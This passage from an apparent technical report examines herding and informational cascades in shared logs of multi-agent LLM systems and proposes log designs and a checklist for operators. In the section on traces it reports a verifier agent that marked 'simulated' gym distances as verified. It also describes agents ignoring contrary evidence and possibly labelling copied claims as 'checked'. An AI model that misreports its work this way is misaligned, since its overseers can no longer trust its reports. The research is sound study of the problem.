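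By that count, the comparison between the two starting points is weaker than it looks. All four groups that settled on the cache were among the ten that started with an empty log. If the starting point made no difference, this would happen by chance 4% of the time. With 20 groups for each starting point and the same proportions, the figure would be about 0.2%. Even if all ten groups that started with an empty log had settled on the database, the long-run share of such groups that settle on something else could be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

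Running all the steps takes hundreds of agent decisions. An operator with a smaller budget could start by hiding the log from the agents, because if nearly all of them still agree, the later steps would add little.

### What a trace can show

A trace records an agent's messages, tool calls and, in some systems, reasoning. It can show, without a replay, whether the agent checked a claim before adopting it.

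In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) put teams of three agents to work on seven software-repair tasks. Each task contained a real bug and a test that no correct repair could pass and that the agents were not allowed to change. The agents shared a code repository and an append-only message board. Some teams consisted of three GPT-5.6 Sol agents, while others combined Sol with Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Zhang ran six combinations of team, instructions and tools on all seven tasks, for 42 runs.

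Every event had an identifier, so Zhang could trace whether an agent had only seen a message, cited it, checked it or acted on it. Agents usually posted, verified and then acted. In one run, Sol reported a contradiction between the code and a test, Fable inspected it before telling the others to leave the test alone, and Gemini inspected it again before finishing. When agents check for themselves like this, three entries that agree provide more evidence than one entry and two copies of it.

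Zhang calls this sequence typical but gives no rate for it. The claims were easy to check because they named particular lines of code, and Zhang planted no misleading messages to see whether the agents would reject them. Checking a peer's claim is also not quite the same as searching independently, because an agent that opens the file its peer named can confirm the fault there but may never look anywhere else.

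How much an investigator can learn from a trace also depends on how often the agents cite earlier events. With one set of instructions and tools, 88–92% of each Sol agent's posts cited an earlier event, but with another, only 22–27% did, leaving far fewer links to follow.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports less encouraging results. A Claude model read 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems in full and recorded where the error entered, what contradicted it, and how the agents responded. In 68 runs (72%), evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

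Agents or tools detected a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, and there was some response in 34, usually a new plan or another attempt. None of these responses fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it.

These figures can't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general, because the sample contains only failures. Runs in which an agent used the evidence to correct its error may have succeeded and so been left out. No human checked how reliably the model applied the categories, although in the runs where a human had earlier labeled the step at which the error entered, the model's choice was within one step of that label 59% of the time. The researchers also didn't rerun any agents. A replay without the peer's message could show whether an agent that overlooked the evidence had deferred to its peers or would have overlooked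 it anyway.

### Stated reasons and real ones

The explanation an agent writes may not be what produced its choice, even when it seems to describe a cascade, as in "my test was probably noisy, and three colleagues agree." Zhang notes that reasoning traces can show an agent noticing a conflict or weighing an action, but can't establish that the agent is sincere.

*Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal activity of models that had given in to a unanimous majority. In three of the four models tested, it still detected the premise of the original answer in some agents that no longer stated it. Agreement in the log can therefore overstate how far the agents agree internally. But finding the premise doesn't prove that it could still affect the answer. Artificially strengthening it restored the original answer only in the Qwen models.

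The four steps avoid part of this problem because they compare choices instead of relying on explanations, but they can't identify the reasoning behind those choices either. A replay shows that removing certain entries changes what an agent writes, but this would happen with both a careful Bayesian reader and a model with a trained tendency to agree.

### How little field evidence meets this standard

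Economists struggled to separate herding from common reactions to news, even with decades of trading records. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015), earlier empirical work looked for clusters of similar trades and interpreted them as herding, although a public announcement could have produced the same clusters.

Evidence from working systems of language-model agents is scarcer still. Hashemi and colleagues' song experiment and Hansen and Lee's simulated market each covered some of the four steps, but neither involved a working system. The failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* come from public collections of test tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 agents shared a message board and about 700 joined one course of action.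 This shows mass adoption, but no one measured what the agents would have done without the board.

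## Designing a log that lets later agents correct early errors

When Agent 3 wrote "database" in the debugging case, it logged its best guess about the fault but left out its contrary test result. Later agents can correct an early error more easily if each entry records the agent's test result separately from its guess. An agent can then follow the majority and still pass its test result on to the next reader. The operator can arrange this at several points, starting before any agent reads the log.

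### Before reading: blind first entries

The simplest measure is to hide the log from the first few agents until they have written their entries. Banerjee considered a version of this for his queue. *Optimizing Information in the Herd* (Sgroi, 2002) studies a planner who makes an initial group, called "guinea pigs", choose without seeing each other's choices.

In the simple binary model, the first two agents follow their own tests even when they can see the log, so hiding it makes a difference only from the third agent onwards. Suppose five agents, each with a test that is right 70% of the time, write their answers without seeing the log. At least four of them are wrong 3.1% of the time, and later agents then copy the error. Exactly three are wrong 13.2% of the time. The false option is then one ahead, and a wrong cascade follows in 40.9% of those cases. Exactly two are wrong 30.9% of the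 time, and a wrong cascade follows in 4.7% of those cases. The total risk of a wrong cascade is 9.9%.

| Agents that write blind | Risk that later agents lock in the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None, 1 or 2 | 15.5% |
| 3 or 4 | 12.5% |
| 5 or 6 | 9.9% |
| 7 or 8 | 7.9% |
| 9 or 10 | 6.3% |

Agents are less accurate when they work blind. Agent 5 would be right 82% of the time with the log, but only 70% without it. If the operator counts every correct entry equally, five blind entries are worthwhile only in groups of at least 12 agents. If only the group's final answer matters, the main drawback is that blind agents may repeat each other's work, although they can also run at the same time.

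Blind entries that almost always agree are a warning sign. Five independent tests that are each right 70% of the time will all give the same result only 17% of the time. If most blind groups are unanimous, either the tests are more accurate than the operator thought or the agents share an error.

### What agents did after reading each other's suspicions

*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) tested the value of independence on a task close to debugging. Agents that had taken part in a failed run voted privately on which components had caused the failure, and the researchers combined the votes. In one condition, agents wrote their own reports before voting, and in another they also read everyone else's. The study used three models on three sets of cases, for nine pairings.

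Reading the reports made unanimous votes more common in all nine pairings, raising the share of unanimous cases from 0–39% to 30–79%. On one set of cases, a simulated trading firm with 12 agents, accuracy fell by 49 percentage points with two of the models and by 13 with the third. On the other two sets, the changes in accuracy were small and not statistically significant.

In the trading cases, one data feed reported financial results from the future, which was odd but harmless. Agents voting on their own usually named the component that was actually faulty. After reading that their peers suspected the Fundamentals Analyst, the agent associated with that feed, many kept their vote for the faulty component and added one for the Analyst. The Analyst then received at least as many votes as the faulty component. With the two worst-affected models, the group switched from a right answer to a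 wrong one in about half the cases and never from wrong to right.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues call this an informational cascade in which agents hedge instead of giving up their own view. It is not a cascade in the strict sense, because the votes still depended on private evidence. The agents also read all the reports at once, so the experiment shows that reading them was harmful but provides little evidence about the influence of early entries.

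Adding a round in which agents questioned each other before voting did not restore their independence. Unanimity fell in eight of the nine pairings, but votes also became longer and less exact in eight of the nine. On the trading cases, accuracy remained 17 to 35 points below independent voting, and the full procedure used four to six times as many tokens.

### When writing: separating the finding from the verdict

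An entry can record what the agent observed, where the observation came from, what the agent concludes, and whether it checked that conclusion or copied it. Agent 3 could have written: "My test points to the cache (output attached). Entries 1 and 2 report separate tests that point to the database. I am treating the database as the likely fault because of those entries." Agent 3's best guess stays the same, but Agent 4 can now also count Agent 3's test result.

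If 21 agents all write this way and readers count the results correctly, the risk of a wrong answer falls from 15.5% to 2.6%. A naive reader also needs the source of each claim, because otherwise it would count Agent 3's conclusion as a third result for the database.

Having agents write down their findings before they reach a verdict can also make the verdict more accurate. In the experiment by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, writing a private report before voting raised accuracy by an average of 8.6 points. The gain was largest where the model had done badly without one. Without reports, GPT-OSS 20B agents marked an average of 7.6 of the 15 components in the trading cases as faulty. After writing reports, most of them either named one component or abstained, and the group's accuracy rose from 37% to 67%. Reports made no significant difference on the set with the shortest logs.

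This took two to five times as many tokens in the two sets where the researchers recorded total token use. An operator can keep entries short by asking agents to log the finding and a link to the full output, but this works only if other agents open the links.

Unanimous results in a log suggest that agents are leaving out contrary findings. If tests are right 70% of the time, about six of 21 results should point to the wrong component, and all 21 would agree only about once in 1,800 logs. The operator can also check whether each entry marked "checked" has a matching test in the trace.

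### Provenance marks

A provenance mark records where an entry came from, such as a tool, a person or another agent. Chen and colleagues tested such marks in their logs of invented facts. When nine of the ten starting entries were false, the marks reduced contamination in only two of five models, although the team had expected them to help. One model's rate of repeating falsehoods fell from 80% to 22%, while another's rose from 31% to 58%.

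In all five models, logs ended up least false with accurate marks, more false with scrambled marks, and most false with misleading marks. The results with scrambled marks were closer to those with misleading marks than to the midpoint between misleading and accurate marks. These comparisons used only three invented facts per model, and the results no longer followed a smooth trend when the researchers added partly accurate marks.

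Labeling entries "written by an agent" helps little if agents' entries are only as accurate as the log they read. Labeling entries "checked" can help more, because a check brings in evidence from outside the log. But an agent that can add this label itself may put it on a claim it merely copied, so it's safer for the system to add the label only after a test has run.

An operator can audit the marks by checking the accuracy of a sample of marked and unmarked entries. If both groups are accurate equally often, the marks give readers no useful information and may be making their judgments worse.

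### When admitting: consistency gates

A consistency gate checks a new entry before the system saves it. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) had a model read a proposed fact and its supporting context five times and score the support from 0 to 1 each time. The gate saved the fact only if the average score was at least 0.7.

Zhang and Li tested the gate on proposed facts, half of which were false. With Qwen2.5 32B, the gate lowered the share of admitted facts that were false to 34% on one set of real conversations and 37% on another. Rejecting facts at random left 48% and 49% false. On a synthetic set with short, clear source texts, the gate left 1.2% false, a result Zhang and Li treat as an upper bound on performance.

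Chen and colleagues tested a simpler gate, which admitted an agent's answer only if it agreed with most of the entries the agent had retrieved. In all five models, the gate helped or made no difference when one of the ten starting entries was false, and did harm or made no difference when nine were false. In a follow-up with three models, the logs ended 73%, 75% and 93% false on average without the gate, and about 99.4% false with it.

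The second result occurs because, with nine false entries out of ten, every sample has a false majority, so the gate rejects every true answer. Only false answers then enter the log, and a model that would otherwise have corrected it can never do so.

The two gates differ mainly in what they compare an entry with. On the synthetic set, Zhang and Li's gate compared each fact with its source text. On the conversation sets, it checked for support in the agent's memory, which the researchers had already loaded with the correct version of each tested fact. Agreement with the reference was therefore good evidence of truth on all three sets. Chen and colleagues used the log itself as the reference, so their gate protected whichever answer was already ahead. They don't claim the result applies to more sophisticated gates.

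A debugging gate should therefore check whether the attached test output supports the entry, without considering whether other agents agree. It will still make mistakes. Zhang and Li's gate rejected 7% of the correct facts in one set of conversations and 42% in the other, where the supporting evidence was often implicit or scattered over many turns. The gate used five readings per fact, which together took about a third of a second. A faster version used only one reading but did worse on the conversations where the two were compared.

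The operator should keep rejected entries and read a sample of them. If most of the sampled entries have good evidence attached but contradict the log's majority view, the gate is rejecting entries for disagreeing with the majority.

### When displaying: counts and rankings

In Hashemi and colleagues' song experiment, sorting songs by popularity moved the groups further from their independent choices. The shared summary in the fault-finding experiment similarly listed the components that more than one agent had flagged. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues suggest removing that list to see whether the convergence weakens, but they have not tested this.

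Hiding popularity completely can make false majorities more common, because a count is useful when the entries behind it are independent. Chen and colleagues tried a search that returned each distinct answer only once. When one starting entry in ten was false, the share of runs with a false majority rose from 53% under random sampling to 90%. When nine were false, it fell from 93% to 83%. A reader who sees one entry for each answer can't tell that nine entries support one of them. Removing duplicates may not explain the whole effect, because the test also changed the share of unrelated entries, which made up about 60% of the search results.

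A better display would count tests separately from the entries that only cite them. Instead of "database 19, cache 1", it could read "database: 2 tests; cache: 1 test; 17 other entries cite these". This format follows from the theory, but an operator would still have to try it on the agents in question. It also works only if entries record their sources accurately.

The operator can test whether the display influences a group by running the same cases with the items sorted by count and again with them in random order. If the conclusions differ, or if agents seldom inspect anything below the top few items, the ranking is affecting what they learn.

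### When checking: spending verification early

Operators rarely have the resources to verify every entry. Suppose they can add 30 verified true entries while the log grows by 150. Adding them at the start helps far more than adding them at the end.

To see why, take a log of *n* entries with a false share *f*. One verified entry leaves the number of false entries unchanged and raises the total by one, so the false share becomes

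*f* × *n*/(*n* + 1)

A verified entry lowers the false share by a factor of 10/11 in a log of ten, but only by 159/160 in a log of 159. Several verified entries multiply these factors. Chen and colleagues add up their logarithms and call the total the log-dilution:

Log-dilution = Σ ln[(*n* + 1)/*n*]

The sum has one term for each verified entry, where *n* is the size of the log just before that entry. When verified entries are consecutive, the fractions cancel, and the sum is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the final size to the starting size. If a log grows from 10 entries to 160 and 30 of the new entries are verified, the sum is ln(40/10) when the verified entries come first and ln(160/130) when they come last. When they are spread evenly, every fifth new entry is verified, and the sum is about a fifth of ln(160/10).

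| Position of the 30 verified entries | Log-dilution | The false share is multiplied by | Average final false share, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.39 | 0.25 | 23% |
| Spread evenly | 0.55 | 0.57 | 52% |
| Last | 0.21 | 0.81 | 73% |

All three logs contain the same 30 verified entries. The last column assumes that agents write the other 120 by copying true and false entries in proportion to their shares of the log, as in Pólya's urn, which leaves the average false share unchanged. The logs end up so different because agents copied from a log with a lower false share in the first case and a higher one in the last.

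Chen and colleagues measured how the timing of verified entries affected a log that started with nine false entries out of ten. They used 15 verified entries in 150 steps. The log ended with a false majority in 20% of runs when the verified entries came first, 33% when they were spread evenly, 40% when they came last and 47% when there were none. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, and early checking lowered the rate by 27 percentage points, less than the 33-point target the researchers had set in advance.

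The ranking of the schedules was more consistent than the size of the differences between them. With 45 verified entries, false majorities occurred in 7% of runs when the verified entries came first and 47% when they came last, which was no better than no checking. The researchers then made 220 runs for each schedule with 45, 75 and 120 verified entries, and early checking always left the smallest share of false entries. With 45 verified entries, the final false share averaged 59% of its maximum possible level when the checks came first, 67% when they were spread evenly and 77% when they came last.

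Correcting a log by appending entries takes a lot of work once most of the log is false. If nine of ten entries are false, it takes eight new verified entries to equal the number of false ones, and if 144 of 160 are false, it takes 128. At that stage, retracting the false entries or excluding them from the search takes less work, as long as the operator is sure which ones are false.

Early checking is failing if the share of false entries keeps rising after the verified entries go in, or if agents' searches don't return the verified entries. The operator can test the search by entering the question an agent would ask.

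### When a stronger test can do harm

The agents in these timing experiments had no tests of their own, so an early verified entry could not discourage them from testing. Agents that do have tests may copy a strong early result instead of running them, which is a problem if the check behind that result can be wrong.

Suppose the operator can give one agent a test that is right 90% of the time, while every other agent has a test that is right 70% of the time. If Agent 1 gets the better test and everyone knows it, all later agents copy its result, and the group is wrong 10% of the time. The risk of ending with the wrong answer falls to 6.4% if the operator instead waits until one option is two entries ahead and gives the better test to the next agent. That agent will follow its result even if it contradicts the log, and if it does, later agents' own tests will again influence their choices.

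*Steering the Herd* (2025) studies this kind of control in general. A planner can spend resources to change the precision of agents' private signals, while the agents also learn from earlier choices. In the example above, another 70% test would be wasted once the database is two ahead, because it couldn't change the agent's entry. The paper also finds that a planner who wants agents to choose a particular option sometimes deliberately makes their signals less informative. An operator who decides which agents get good tools has similar power over a log's conclusion, and could sway it by accident.

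The best time to run a resource-intensive but fallible check is after agents have written a few independent entries and before copies of those entries build up. A check that proves the answer can come first, because later agents can then safely copy that answer.

### When copying is worth keeping

In the simple binary model, reading the log roughly halves an agent's error rate. Telling agents to distrust each other would give up that gain. It would also make them slower to adopt a shared date format or to accept a trace that proves where the fault is.

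The difficulty is that measures that help agents resist a wrong log tend to make them resist a right one too. Whether reading the log helps depends on four quantities:

Gain in accuracy = (1 − *a*)*bc* − *a*(1 − *b*)*h*

Here *a* is the agent's accuracy on its own, *b* is the probability that the log's answer is right, *c* is how often an agent that is wrong accepts a right answer from the log, and *h* is how often an agent that is right switches to a wrong one. The first term counts errors that the log corrects, and the second counts right answers that it makes wrong. The formula assumes that the agent's errors are independent of the log's.

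When peers were unanimous, asking Qu and colleagues' models to reflect lowered the rate at which they corrected a wrong answer after seeing right ones (*c*) from 52.7% to 33.4%, and the rate at which they abandoned a right answer after seeing wrong ones (*h*) from 63.9% to 41.2%. At these rates, a log that is right 84.5% of the time would raise the accuracy of an agent that is right 70% of the time alone by 6.4 percentage points without reflection and 4.0 with it. A log that is right half the time would lower the agent's accuracy by 14.5 points without reflection and 9.4 with it.

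With or without reflection, the log has to be right about 74% of the time before reading it helps. Reflection therefore reduced the log's influence without making the models better at telling good entries from bad. An operator should judge an instruction to be sceptical by both rates, because a fall in *h* alone may only mean that the agent is ignoring the log.

Agents can do better than doubting every entry if each entry shows whether the agent that wrote it tested the claim or copied it. A reader that follows two separate tests but ignores 17 copies can accept good evidence without following the majority.

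### Checklist

1. Have the first few agents write before they can read the log. Five is a reasonable start for a group of 12 or more.
2. Require each entry to give the agent's own finding and its source, including when the finding contradicts the agent's conclusion.
3. Let the system mark an entry as checked, and confirm from time to time that marked entries are right more often than unmarked ones.
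4. Compare new entries with test output or source documents. Don't reject an entry because it disagrees with the log.
5. Show how many separate tests support each answer, and leave copies out of the count.
6. Spend most of the verification budget while the log is short. If the check is fallible, wait until the blind entries are in.
7. Retract entries that turn out to be false, and make sure that searches return the correction.
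8. Measure how often agents accept good entries as well as how often they resist bad ones.
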